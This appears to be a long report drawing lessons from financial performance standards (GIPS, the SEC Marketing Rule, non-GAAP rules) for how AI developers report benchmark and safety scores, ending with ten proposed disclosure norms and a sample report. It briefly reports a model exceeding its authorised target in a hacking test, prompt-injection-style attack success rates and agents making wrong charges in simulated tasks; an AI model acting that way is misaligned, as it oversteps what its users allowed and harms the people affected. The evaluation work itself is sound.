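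The safety comparison in the introduction to OpenAI's launch post has a similar limit. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a difficult or impossible hacking task, while Astra never did. The 48% was for Sol without production safeguards. OpenAI had also designed the test in light of an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, so it measures behaviour the company already knew it had to fix.

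Tests built from an old model's failures can show progress where there is none. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing on any of 1,000 items. The old model fails on about 100, and its developer turns those into a new safety test. The new model fails on about 10 of them, so the developer can report 90% fewer failures. Running the old model again on the same 100 items would reveal the mistake, because it would also fail on only about 10.

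Re-running the test is not enough if the old model's failures are consistent. Suppose the old model always mishandles one kind of request and the new model always mishandles another. On a test built from the old model's failures, the failure rate would drop from 100% to zero however many times the developer repeated it, even though users would now meet a different problem. The developer could rightly say it had fixed the known fault, but to claim that the new model is safer overall, it would need fresh items chosen without looking at either model's failures.

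A narrow baseline is right when it matches the decision. A customer deciding whether to upgrade from Sol needs Sol's results, at the same effort level and with the same safeguards, and can ignore Gemini. An engineer testing a new filter should compare the same model with and without it, since any other comparison would mix the filter's effect with the model's. A test built from past failures is the best way to confirm that a developer has fixed them. But a buyer choosing between companies needs scores for rivals' current models, and someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use needs its actual failure rate, because a model that improves greatly on a bad one may still fail too often.

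## What finance requires of reported performance

Investment managers can make their results look better in much the same ways as AI developers can. A manager with dozens of clients has dozens of returns to choose from, and can start the record on any date and compare it with any market index. Before the industry had common standards, a sales presentation might show one of the manager's best accounts as "representative". Another might average only the current clients' returns, leaving out clients who had lost money and left. Others began the record just after a bad year.

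These choices can change reported returns a lot even when skill is the same. Suppose ten accounts follow the same strategy, and chance makes their annual returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. By the winner's curse formula, the best account should beat the average by about 4.6 points. Leaving out former clients can also raise the reported return. If ten accounts average 6% and the two that closed averaged −4%, the other eight average 8.5%.

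The Association for Investment Management and Research, now called CFA Institute, wrote standards against such practices for the American profession. In 1995 it sponsored a committee to turn these into global standards, and the first Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) appeared in April 1999. The 2005 edition merged the national versions into a single standard for 25 countries. The current edition, CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), took effect in January 2020. Firms adopt it voluntarily, but a firm that claims to comply must meet every requirement that applies to it.

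### Which accounts count

GIPS reporting is based on the composite, a group of accounts that a firm manages under a similar mandate, objective or strategy. Every actual, fee-paying, discretionary segregated account must belong to at least one composite. A segregated account holds one client's money, and it is discretionary if the client leaves the manager free enough to carry out the strategy. Firms must leave non-discretionary accounts out of composites because the returns on those accounts partly reflect the client's decisions.

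Firms may include accounts that pay no fees in a composite, such as accounts holding the firm's own money, if they treat them like the other accounts. When firms report returns after actual fees, they must show what share of the composite these accounts make up, since accounts without fees raise the average return. Firms must include a pooled fund in any composite whose definition it fits. A firm doesn't have to create a composite just for a fund unless it also offers the fund's strategy through segregated accounts.

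Other provisions stop firms from rearranging accounts once they know the results. Firms must add new accounts to composites on a consistent schedule and keep closed accounts in the historical record up to their last full measurement period. They can move an account to another composite only if the client has changed its mandate or a redefinition of the composite makes the move appropriate, and the account's past returns must stay in the original composite. Firms cannot apply changes to a composite's definition to earlier years.

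Firms can set a minimum account size for a composite but can't change it retroactively. Shashoua (2026), in *Global Investment Performance Standards*, reports that 60% of firms with more than $10 billion in assets use such minimums. A composite can therefore exclude smaller accounts that follow the strategy, but the report must disclose the minimum.

Prospective clients can also find out about strategies that a firm no longer promotes. The firm must list its composites, including those that ended in the past five years, and give the list to any prospective client who asks. The client can then request the report for any composite on the list. Each report gives the date the composite's record begins and the date the firm created the composite. If the second date is several years after the first, the firm already knew the accounts' early returns when it chose how to group them. AI developers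 rarely publish anything comparable about abandoned model variants or about when they chose a metric.

### Periods, benchmarks and spread

A firm's first report on a composite must cover at least five years, or the composite's whole life if that is shorter. The firm then adds another year of results each year until the report covers at least ten. It can attach results that don't meet the standards only if they are from before 2000 for most strategies, or before 2006 for real estate, private equity and some accounts with bundled fees.

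Firms may show other periods only in addition to the required ones. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards for Fiduciary Management Providers to UK Pension Schemes* (2020) gives the example of a market that falls sharply in January and February and then steadies. A manager may report the two parts of the year separately if the report also contains the required periods. Showing only the selected periods would be misleading, especially if the manager picked them for their high returns.

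The report must show each year's return next to that of a benchmark, which in finance usually means a market index. The benchmark has to reflect the composite's strategy and can't be a price-only index, which ignores dividends. If share prices rise 5% and dividends add 2%, a fund that returns 6% beats the price-only index but trails the market's total return of 7%. A firm that finds no appropriate benchmark may omit one but must explain why. If it replaces a benchmark retroactively, it must disclose the change for at least a year, or longer if the change still matters to readers.

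GIPS also requires firms to report how much the accounts' returns differed within each year. The firm can choose the measure, such as the standard deviation or the gap between the highest and lowest returns, but must name it. A composite with five or fewer accounts for the full year is exempt. Once 36 monthly returns exist, the report must also show how much the returns of the composite and its benchmark varied over the past three years. The first figure shows whether clients had similar results and the second shows how much returns fluctuated over time, so a single average cannot replace either.

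### Errors, firm-wide compliance and verification

When a firm finds a material error in a composite report, it must correct the report and send the new version to its current verifier, and to any current clients and former verifiers who received the old one. It must also make every reasonable effort to reach current prospective clients and investors who received the old version. It doesn't have to track down former clients. The corrected report must describe the change for at least a year, although versions for people who never received the old one can omit the description.

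Compliance applies to the whole firm, so a manager cannot certify only its best strategy. A firm also cannot claim to be "compliant except for" one requirement. But firms have some freedom in how they define themselves, because a subsidiary or division can count as the firm if it presents itself to the public as a distinct business. CFA Institute recommends, but does not require, the broadest meaningful definition of the firm.

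Outside verification is optional but strongly recommended, and an unverified firm must disclose that it "has not been independently verified". The verifier tests whether the firm has designed and applied suitable policies, but gives no assurance that any particular report is accurate. A firm that wants assurance about one composite can pay for a separate performance examination.

### Weighting by money or by client

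Including every account doesn't settle what the composite's return is, because the firm still has to average the accounts. Suppose a composite contains two:

| Account | Value at start | Return | Value at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $90 million | 4% | $93.6 million |
| Small | $10 million | 14% | $11.4 million |
| Both together | $100 million | 5% | $105.0 million |

Weighting the accounts by their assets gives 5%, the return on the average dollar, and weighting them equally gives 9%, the return for the average client. If the benchmark returned 6%, the manager trailed it by 1 point under the first weighting and beat it by 3 under the second. Choosing between a per-item and a per-task average is the same kind of choice.

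GIPS requires asset weighting for composites like this one and only recommends showing the equal-weighted return as well. The required figure can be the higher one. If the large account had returned 14% and the small one 4%, asset weighting would give 13% and equal weighting would still give 9%. The rule is useful because it prevents managers from switching to whichever average is higher.

This composite also falls under the exemption for five or fewer accounts, so the manager could report 5% without disclosing the 10-point gap between the two clients' returns. The average describes neither return well.

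In the version for fiduciary managers, who make investment decisions for UK pension schemes, CFA Institute instead defines the composite return as the equal-weighted average of the schemes' relative returns, so a small scheme counts as much as a large one. This suits trustees who want to know how a typical scheme has done with a manager, because one very large client can't dominate the result. Finance therefore fixes the weighting for each kind of report, but it has no single correct weighting either.

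### The US Marketing Rule

American investment advisers also face binding rules. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted its Marketing Rule in December 2020, and advisers had to comply from November 2022. The rule, published as *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), forbids advertisements that include or exclude results, or present time periods, in a way that isn't "fair and balanced". Advisers must also have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate any material statement of fact if the SEC asks, and must keep the working papers behind the returns they advertise.

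An adviser that advertises a gross return, before fees, must also show the net return, after fees, at least as prominently. At a gross return of 8% a year, $100,000 grows to about $216,000 over ten years. If fees reduce the return to 7%, the client ends up with about $197,000.

Gross and net returns must cover the same period and use the same method. The SEC staff's *Marketing Compliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2021, last updated January 2026) applies this requirement to private funds that buy investments with borrowed money and collect their investors' cash later. Measuring from the date investors pay in shortens the period and can raise the annual return. In the staff's view, a fund breaks the rule if it measures its gross return from the first purchase and compares it only with a net return measured from the later date. The change of method would hide part of the cost of fees, much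 as xAI's comparison of single attempts with votes over 64 answers hid o3-mini-high's lead.

Advertisements must show returns over one, five and ten years, with equal prominence, for periods ending no earlier than the latest calendar year-end. If a portfolio hasn't existed for one of those periods, the advertisement must show returns over its whole life instead. Private funds are exempt from the prescribed periods, and the staff allow other advisers about a month after year-end to calculate new figures. An adviser that advertises the results of similar portfolios may leave some out only if doing so doesn't make the results materially higher or change the prescribed periods.

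In March 2025 the staff relaxed the fee requirement for extracts, which are returns on one investment or a group of investments within a portfolio. Fees usually apply to the whole portfolio, so a net return for one holding can be hard to calculate. The staff said they wouldn't recommend enforcement action against an adviser that shows only an extract's gross return, on four conditions:

1. The advertisement clearly identifies the return as gross.
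2. It also gives the whole portfolio's gross and net returns.
3. Those returns are at least as prominent as the extract's and easy to compare with it.
4. They cover the entire period of the extract.

The two sets of figures don't have to be on the same page. The staff took a similar position on measures such as yield and volatility, but not on total return. Staff answers have no legal force, so this position concerns enforcement and doesn't change the rule. The equivalent in an AI report would be to allow a striking result on one task as long as the score for the whole benchmark is just as easy to find.

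Advisers can also mislead by deducting a lower fee than new clients will pay. If an account paid 0.5% a year but new clients will pay 1%, a footnote in the 2020 release appeared to require the higher fee in the calculation. Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff Publishes New Marketing Rule FAQs* (2026) explains that the staff have since said that whether advisers must use it depends on the circumstances, including what the advertisement discloses. The law firm takes this to mean that the advertisement should also illustrate the difference in some way. The same question arises when benchmark scores come from an effort level that customers can't buy.

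### Results that no client received

The Marketing Rule is stricter about hypothetical performance, meaning results that no actual portfolio achieved. This includes backtests, which apply a strategy to past prices to see how it would have done, and projections. The adviser must adopt policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely financial situation and objectives of the intended audience. It must also give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations.

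Backtests can be misleading even when the arithmetic is right. In a 1996 case described by the SEC, an adviser advertised a market-timing programme that had changed during the period of the backtest. Some of its trading strategies had not been available at the start. In a 2000 case, the SEC held that calling backtested returns "hypothetical" did not fully convey their limitations.

Stockbrokers recently gained more freedom to show projections. Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that in October the SEC approved an exception to a long-standing ban by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. A securities lawyer told Almazora that the exception's conditions came from the Marketing Rule "nearly word for word". Brokers must match projections to a suitable audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of their sources.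 The exception generally does not cover advertisements to the general public.

FINRA doesn't generally expect brokers to verify every assumption behind projections they pass on from other companies, but they should evaluate the source and check that the available information supports the projection. An AI developer that copies a rival's published score into its own table is in a similar position.

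### Company-defined profit figures

Public companies face a version of the configuration problem. American accounting rules (GAAP) define standard profit figures, but many companies also publish non-GAAP measures that leave out certain costs. Suppose a company earns $40 million before tax under GAAP, after spending $25 million on restructuring and giving staff $35 million in shares. It can add back both costs and report an "adjusted profit" of $100 million.

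An adjusted profit figure may help an investor predict next year's profit by leaving out the cost of a restructuring that won't happen again. But if the company pays its staff in shares every year, leaving out that cost makes the business look more profitable than it is.

Since 2003, SEC rules have required companies that publish such measures to include the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which shows each adjustment between the two. In filings and earnings releases, the GAAP figure must also be at least as prominent as the company's own measure. A headline that gave only the $100 million would break that requirement. SEC staff have also warned that a measure may mislead if it removes one-off losses but keeps one-off gains from the same period.

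IFRS 18, one of the international accounting standards that most other countries use, will impose a similar requirement for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. Companies that use their own profit measures in public communications will have to list them in one note to their accounts, explain how they calculate them, and reconcile each to the nearest standard total. Auditors will check the note because it is part of the financial statements. Measures that aren't totals of income and expenses, such as free cash flow, aren't covered.

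An equivalent of the American prominence rule would have required OpenAI's launch table to show GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% from the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness beside the 99.9%, in type at least as large.

### Enforcement and evidence

The strongest evidence that GIPS has some force comes from cases in which managers falsely claimed to comply. *ZPR Investment Management Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Martin, 2017) sets out a federal appeals court's judgment on one such case. In late 2008, the investment firm ZPR published magazine advertisements that claimed GIPS compliance but left out the required recent returns, which would have shown the firm trailing its benchmark by as much as ten percentage points. The advertisements gave returns for a longer period, over which ZPR had beaten the benchmark.

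ZPR's operations manager had warned the owner, Max Zavanelli, that the advertisements broke the standards. Zavanelli replied that prospective clients would get the missing figures before they invested. The firm made the same argument in court and pointed out that the data was also on its website. The court rejected these arguments because many institutional investors use GIPS compliance to decide which firms to consider at all. A later correction couldn't undo the advantage ZPR had gained at that stage, and the advertisements didn't refer readers to the website.

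The SEC barred Zavanelli from the industry and fined him $570,000 and the firm $250,000. The court upheld most of the decision but set aside the violation and penalties connected with a December 2009 newsletter, which contained a claim of compliant numbers on one page and a disclaimer of compliance on the next. JD Supra's *SEC Administrative Law Judge Bars Investment Manager for Misrepresenting GIPS Compliance* reports that, in an earlier case, a judge barred an adviser at Locke Capital Management and ordered payment of more than $3.5 million for false claims.

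These cases show that a voluntary standard can have legal consequences once a firm advertises that it complies. They also show the limits of enforcement, since ZPR promised the SEC in 2010 that it would change its advertisements, then published three more non-compliant ones in 2011. In 2024, the SEC also fined five advisers for advertising hypothetical performance without the required audience policies.

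GIPS has spread mainly where clients ask for it. Shashoua reports that more than 1,600 organisations claim compliance, including the 25 largest asset managers. Managers of alternative investments, such as private equity, have been slower to adopt it. Sean Gilligan, a consultant who serves on a GIPS technical committee, said that these managers don't want to comply unless they have to, and investors don't want to limit whom they can hire. The number of compliant firms shows that the standard helps firms win business, but it doesn't show how much more accurate their reports are. Firms that already kept good records would also find it easiest to comply.

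The evidence on non-GAAP measures is more direct, but mixed. Large American companies use these measures much more widely than they did in the 1990s. The rise began before the 2003 rules existed, and the rules weren't meant to make the measures rare, so a better test of the rules is whether companies now exclude the right costs.

Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, compared the costs that companies excluded from non-GAAP earnings before and after the SEC intervened. They judged an exclusion to be of high quality if the cost was temporary and did not predict costs in later years. Exclusions improved overall after the intervention, and the companies that stopped publishing non-GAAP earnings had previously made worse exclusions than others. But the quality of "special items", a category meant for unusual costs, declined, and the researchers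 suggested that managers had started moving recurring expenses into it. Other changes in those years may have contributed to these results. The study is still a useful warning for AI evaluation, because a developer that has to disclose one kind of adjustment could move its tuning to another.

Disclosure also depends on readers being able to use it. Research cited in the SEC's 2020 release found that many investors had difficulty working out fees from the information they were given. Disclosure is also expensive to prepare. The SEC estimated that the Marketing Rule's performance provisions would cost about $673 million in the first year, an average of $49,000 for each of 13,724 advisers. The largest part of this was for the prescribed time periods, which would take each affected adviser 35 hours to set up and 28 hours a year after that.

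### Counterparts in AI evaluation

Most of these rules have a counterpart in AI evaluation, though none carries over exactly:

| Rule in finance | Practice it stops | Counterpart in AI evaluation | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every qualifying account goes into a composite | Showing the best account | Report all runs and variants that fit a definition set in advance | Developers can always make more runs |
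| Five to ten years of returns, or prescribed periods | Starting after a bad year | Keep reporting the same benchmarks from one model to the next | Benchmarks leak into training data or become too easy |
| A benchmark that fits the strategy | Beating an easy index | Compare with current rivals under the same conditions | A shared harness can favour one company's models |
| One fixed weighting | Picking the higher average | Choose the weights before seeing the scores | Tasks have no common unit |
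| Spread of account returns | Hiding uneven results in an average | Report each task and the variation between runs | Details of successful attacks may be dangerous |
| Net return beside gross | Quoting a return no client gets | Put the score of the product on sale beside the best score | Customers use different settings, so there are many "net" scores |
| Limits on hypothetical performance | Presenting a backtest as a track record | Label scores from settings that customers can't use | Launch posts reach everyone, so developers can't choose the audience |
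| Reconciliation to a standard profit figure | Replacing that figure with a kinder one | Show each step from the standard configuration to the headline | The steps don't add up in a unique way |
| Corrections go to those who received the error | Leaving wrong figures in use | Publish dated corrections | Developers don't know who copied the old score |

The first difference in the table changes what a complete record means. A manager has only one set of returns for 2025, so including every account produces a natural total. Benchmark runs have no such total because a developer can always run the test again. In this respect a benchmark score is more like a backtest than a track record, and people in finance treat backtests with much more suspicion. A leaked benchmark makes the resemblance closer, because a model trained on the answers is like a trading strategy designed by someone who already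 knows which shares rose. Rerunning also lets outsiders with access to the model and the test items check a published score, which investors can't do with a manager's returns.

Money gives finance a natural way to weight and combine results. The two accounts in the example together grew from $100 million to $105 million, regardless of how their returns are averaged. AI evaluation has no similar unit for comparing the value of a solved mathematics problem, a repaired software bug and a resisted attack.

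The lack of a common unit also complicates reconciliation. In the profit example, the two adjustments are $25 million and $35 million regardless of order. For Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, the size of each adjustment depends on the order. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort in the standard harness and 98.6% at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter. Changing the harness first adds 61.5 points, and raising the effort then adds 1.9. Raising the effort first adds 27.5 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. An evaluator can publish all four scores, but can't say how much of the 63.4-point gain is due to each change without choosing an order or some other convention.

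Fully disclosing an AI safety test can endanger people, which publishing a bad investment return rarely does. The records of the 15 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's computer-use test would help researchers check the result, but they would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the attacks. GIPS verification suggests a partial solution, since verifiers inspect records that the public never sees. But a verifier of dangerous-capability tests would need to keep the records secure as well as judge them fairly, and readers would have to trust conclusions they couldn't check.

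## Disclosure norms for evaluation reports

AI developers have no equivalent of GIPS, a single standard that a company can claim to follow in everything it publishes about performance. Several narrower schemes cover what evaluators should record and disclose. They have basics in common, such as stating the uncertainty in a score, but include little guidance on which of several correct averages to use as the headline figure.

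### What existing schemes ask for

The American guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, is a voluntary draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the January draft when it published its own guidance in July.

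According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", encourages them to release transcripts, and asks them to qualify their claims. It treats the number of attempts per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead, since a single run can't show whether a model fails on the same items every time.

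NIST is also drafting guidance on measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have access to an AI system. It opened the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment from 24 November until 22 February.

The international network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated benchmarks. The guidance does not cover interpreting results, testing safeguards or testing how models tend to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Most of the attack and cheating rates that companies publish fall into those areas.

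*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers a narrower subject in more detail. Its checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks includes representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. It doesn't specify which statistic should come first. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

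Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, compared reports on three models from spring 2025 with STREAM. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but any single evaluation usually met far fewer. No report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question or a description of what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison shows developers' earlier practice rather than their later compliance.

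*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for organising published evaluation results. The researchers based its list of things to report on 52 papers, and refined the system through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. It links each score to the exact subset, metric and source behind it, and flags missing settings, thin documentation and conflicting results. By design, it records whether a score is pass@1 or something else, but doesn't tell evaluators which to choose or set a pass mark.

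Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the limit on response length or the temperature. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them on average. The data come largely from evaluation software and leaderboards, so some settings that count as missing may appear in a developer's own documents.

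Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party. Of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 52% contained scores that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. The threshold isn't adjusted for sampling noise, so some of these conflicts may be due to chance. For example, two single runs of model A on the same 100 invented items would differ by more than 5 points about one time in six.

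Legal duties are less specific. According to the international network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means the results must not come from faults in the method, must hold outside the test, and must be repeatable by other people. A developer could meet all three requirements with either a per-item or a per-task average.

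In the United States, California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 with similar requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. None of these requirements specifies how a developer should average its scores.

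### Ten norms

The norms below are listed in the order a reporting team would need them. Proposals marked "New" go beyond the schemes above.

| Norm | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the primary metric before testing, by default the single-attempt mean | Preregistration is established advice; the default is new |
| 2. List every evaluation and model variant in scope, including dropped ones | New, adapted from finance |
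| 3. Give per-item and per-task averages with standard errors | NIST and *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover uncertainty; requiring both averages is new |
| 4. Put any multi-attempt score beside the primary one with equal prominence, and state k, the selector and the cost | New, adapted from finance |
| 5. Give safety rates by attempt count and setting, with trial counts and the worst setting | New as a set; Princeton University asks for worst-case results |
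| 6. State one configuration for the headline and show the others | *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for alternative conditions; tying the headline to one configuration is new |
| 7. Run baselines under the same conditions or explain the gap | Existing advice from *STREAM (ChemBio)* and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| 8. Keep item-level results for checking | Existing advice from NIST and others |
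| 9. Log corrections | New, adapted from finance |
| 10. State who verified what | Reuel and colleagues record who reported a score; stating what the verifier checked is new, adapted from finance |

### Before the test

A team that has already seen its results can usually find a flattering way to summarise them. Of the four main summaries of models A and B, A leads on the per-item average and pass@4, and B leads on the per-task average and pass^4. Each developer could choose a summary after the test that shows its own model ahead. Even if two models were equally good, a developer choosing among four independent measures would have a 19% chance of finding at least one on which its model led significantly in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

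Declaring the primary metric in advance removes most of that freedom. The declaration should also specify the items, the weights, the number of attempts, and how refusals and unfinished runs are treated. It needs a date that outsiders can check, for example through a public registry. Reuel and colleagues' system has a field for a link to such a declaration, but that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

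The single-attempt mean, ideally estimated from several attempts, is a sensible default for the primary metric because it matches ordinary use. Some tests need a different one, such as pass@k for mathematics with a proof checker, and the report should explain the choice.

The list of evaluations helps readers detect selective reporting across benchmarks. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and its developer runs both on 20 unrelated benchmarks. If the standard error of each difference in score is 2.7 points and the developer publishes only the ten results most favourable to the new model, it will appear to have gained about 2 points on average. A reader who can see from the list that ten results are missing will take the gain less seriously.

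A complete list of model variants could include hundreds of training checkpoints, so a more practical list would cover every version that the team considered for release or ran on the final benchmark. It should give each version's score and explain how the team chose the winner. In its guidance, the international network already asks evaluators who adjust a test between runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If teams documented model variants in the same way, readers would know how many there were, which they need to know to judge the size of the winner's curse.

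### Presenting the scores

Comparing the two averages is a quick way to detect uneven performance, but performance can be uneven even when the averages are similar. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that agent benchmarks should produce diagnostic results as well as an overall mean, and notes that widely used ones often lack statistical tests. The simplest diagnostic result is a table of scores for each task. A report on a benchmark with 57 subjects can include this table in an appendix.

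Reports should state whether each standard error applies to the benchmark's own questions or to new ones of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind their statistics, and it shows that an average can conceal different patterns of variation. A group of models averaged about 83% both on a task about reading small tables and on one about spotting invalid arguments. Compared with the argument task, the models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more between questions.

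Multi-attempt scores are the easiest to misread. Equal prominence means a headline or chart with A's pass@4 of 92% must also show its single-attempt score of 79%, in type at least as large. The report should say how many attempts the evaluator used for the estimate, what picked the correct answer, and how much all k attempts cost. Cost is often missing. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) found that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers gave the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, but checking whether a paper contains any cost figure takes little judgement.

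Safety results need counts as well as percentages. For example, the overall rate of 0.54% in Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 should appear alongside the worst scenario's 15 successes in 200 attempts. The Princeton researchers also want reports to show how severe the failures were, since averaging gives a badly formatted answer the same weight as a deleted database.

The attack success rate reported for the worst scenario tends to be too high, because that scenario is selected for having the highest measured rate (the winner's curse). If attacks truly succeeded 1% of the time in each of 14 scenarios, the highest rate in a test with 200 attempts per scenario would usually be more than 2%. Repeating the test on the worst scenario with new attempts is a better response to this problem than leaving the result out.

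### Settings and comparisons

The headline score should normally come from the configuration that most customers get, at its default effort level and with its safeguards on. Scores for other configurations, including the highest, can follow in a table. A developer that wants to show the most its model can do can lead with the highest score if the headline identifies it as the highest and the score from the usual configuration is just as visible.

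For open models, the configuration includes the company that hosts them. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting services and found that some returned errors and others cut answers short. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the requested effort level never reached one host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who didn't check would have published scores for three effort levels after testing only one.

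Fair baselines can use different prompts for different models. The international network distinguishes the scoring of answers, which should always be the same, from how evaluators obtain them. Evaluators need to use the same prompt when testing whether it helps one model more than another, but they may need to adapt it to each model when comparing the best that each can do. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for every model risks tuning it to the test, so the report should say how much effort went into each model's setup.

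A test's format can hide a difference between models as well as exaggerate one. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its earlier model o1 when each question asked for a single correct option. The test's creators, SecureBio, later recommended a harder format in which models must find every correct option, and on that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have been too close to their ceiling to show that o3 knew more about a potentially dangerous subject. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio made the recommendation, so it wasn't going against known advice. Evaluators should still report which version of a test they used and how that version might affect the comparison.

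### Records and checks

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations are harder to scrutinise when the methods, code and data stay private. A team that has to keep its questions secret can still publish the result of every attempt under an anonymous item number. Anyone could then recalculate both averages, pass@k and pass^k, and compare two models item by item.

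Such a file can't show whether the grader was right. A checker needs the transcripts for that, and they can also reveal problems that the score doesn't measure. The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from tau-bench's simulated customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. A team should keep its transcripts for at least as long as the company cites the score.

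A log of corrections should give the date, the old figure, the new figure and the reason. With such a log, readers could have followed OpenAI's changes to its launch post for GPT-6 Astra without comparing saved copies of the page.

Finally, a report that calls a score "verified" should name the verifier, list the figures it checked and describe how it checked them. An outside verifier might have recalculated an average from the company's file, rerun a few items, or run the whole test from scratch, and these checks catch different mistakes. Recalculation finds an error in the arithmetic but not a faulty answer key, and a full rerun won't reveal that the company tested 26 other versions.

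### A sample report

The sample report below assumes that an evaluator ran models A and B eight times on the 100 invented items, and that the results matched the models' true success rates. The number after each figure is one standard error for new, independent items of the same three kinds.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, per item (primary) | 79% ± 2 | 72% ± 4 |
| Single attempt, per task | 50% ± 5 | 65% ± 9 |
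| At least one success in four attempts (pass@4), per item | 92% ± 2 | 74% ± 4 |
| Success on all four attempts (pass^4), per item | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 5 |
| Large task, 80 items, single attempt | 90% ± 2 | 75% ± 5 |
| Medium task, 15 items, single attempt | 40% ± 7 | 60% ± 13 |
| Small task, 5 items, single attempt | 20% ± 12 | 60% ± 22 |

| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| Declared on 5 January, before testing | Primary metric: mean success on a single attempt, with equal weight for every item. Refusals and unfinished attempts count as failures. |
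| Versions | Three of A, which scored 71%, 76% and 79%, and one of B. The developer chose the 79% version for release using other tests. |
| Other evaluations | One, which the team abandoned because its grader was faulty |
| Configuration | Default product settings with high effort and no web access. At low effort, A scored 70% and B 69%. |
| Multi-attempt scores | k = 4, estimated from eight attempts. For pass@4, the grader identified the correct answers, and customers don't have this grader. Four attempts cost about $2 per item. |
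| Comparison | Same items, harness, limits and grader for both models |
| Safety | Not tested |
| Item-level results | 1,600 rows published without the questions; transcripts kept for verifiers |
| Corrections | 20 January: a corrected answer key for one medium item raised B from 71% to 72% per item and from 63% to 65% per task. A's scores did not change. |
| Verification | An outside tester recalculated all the scores and reran 20 items. Nobody outside the company checked the list of versions. |

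A fair headline would be "A beats B by 79% to 72% on a single attempt, but B leads on two of the three tasks."

A's 7-point lead on the benchmark's own 100 items has a standard error of about 1 point, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. For new items, the standard error is about 5 points if the two models' errors are unrelated, so the report doesn't show that A would win again. Two of A's other leads, 15 points on the large task and 18 points when each model gets four attempts, are large enough that A can be expected to lead on similar items too. The four-attempt lead is useful only to people who can recognise a correct answer.

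Making eight attempts per item instead of one reduced the standard error of A's per-item average from 3.4 points to 2.2, but it barely changed B's because B's results vary little between attempts.

The sample report gives multi-attempt scores per item, but these scores also depend on the weighting, so a report that gives a pass@4 score without naming the weighting is incomplete. Given A's success rates, its 30 inconsistent items must be split into 16 in the large task, 12 in the medium one and 2 in the small one. With four attempts, A therefore solves 99% of the items in the large task at least once, 75% in the medium task and 38% in the small one. Its per-task pass@4 is 70%, compared with about 66% for B. B led the per-task average by 15 points on a single attempt, and it leads by about 64% to 30% when all four attempts must succeed.

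### Objections to the norms

Cost is a serious objection for some tests. At $0.50 each, the sample report's 1,600 attempts would cost $800, but running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six effort levels in two harnesses cost almost $360,000. Few academic groups could afford that. The international network says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

Under these norms, a team discloses the runs it has made and doesn't have to test every configuration. A team that had the budget for only one attempt per item can report the average and leave out pass^k. This creates a loophole, because a company can avoid publishing an awkward result by never running the test. Independent evaluators can run some of the missing tests if they have access to the model.

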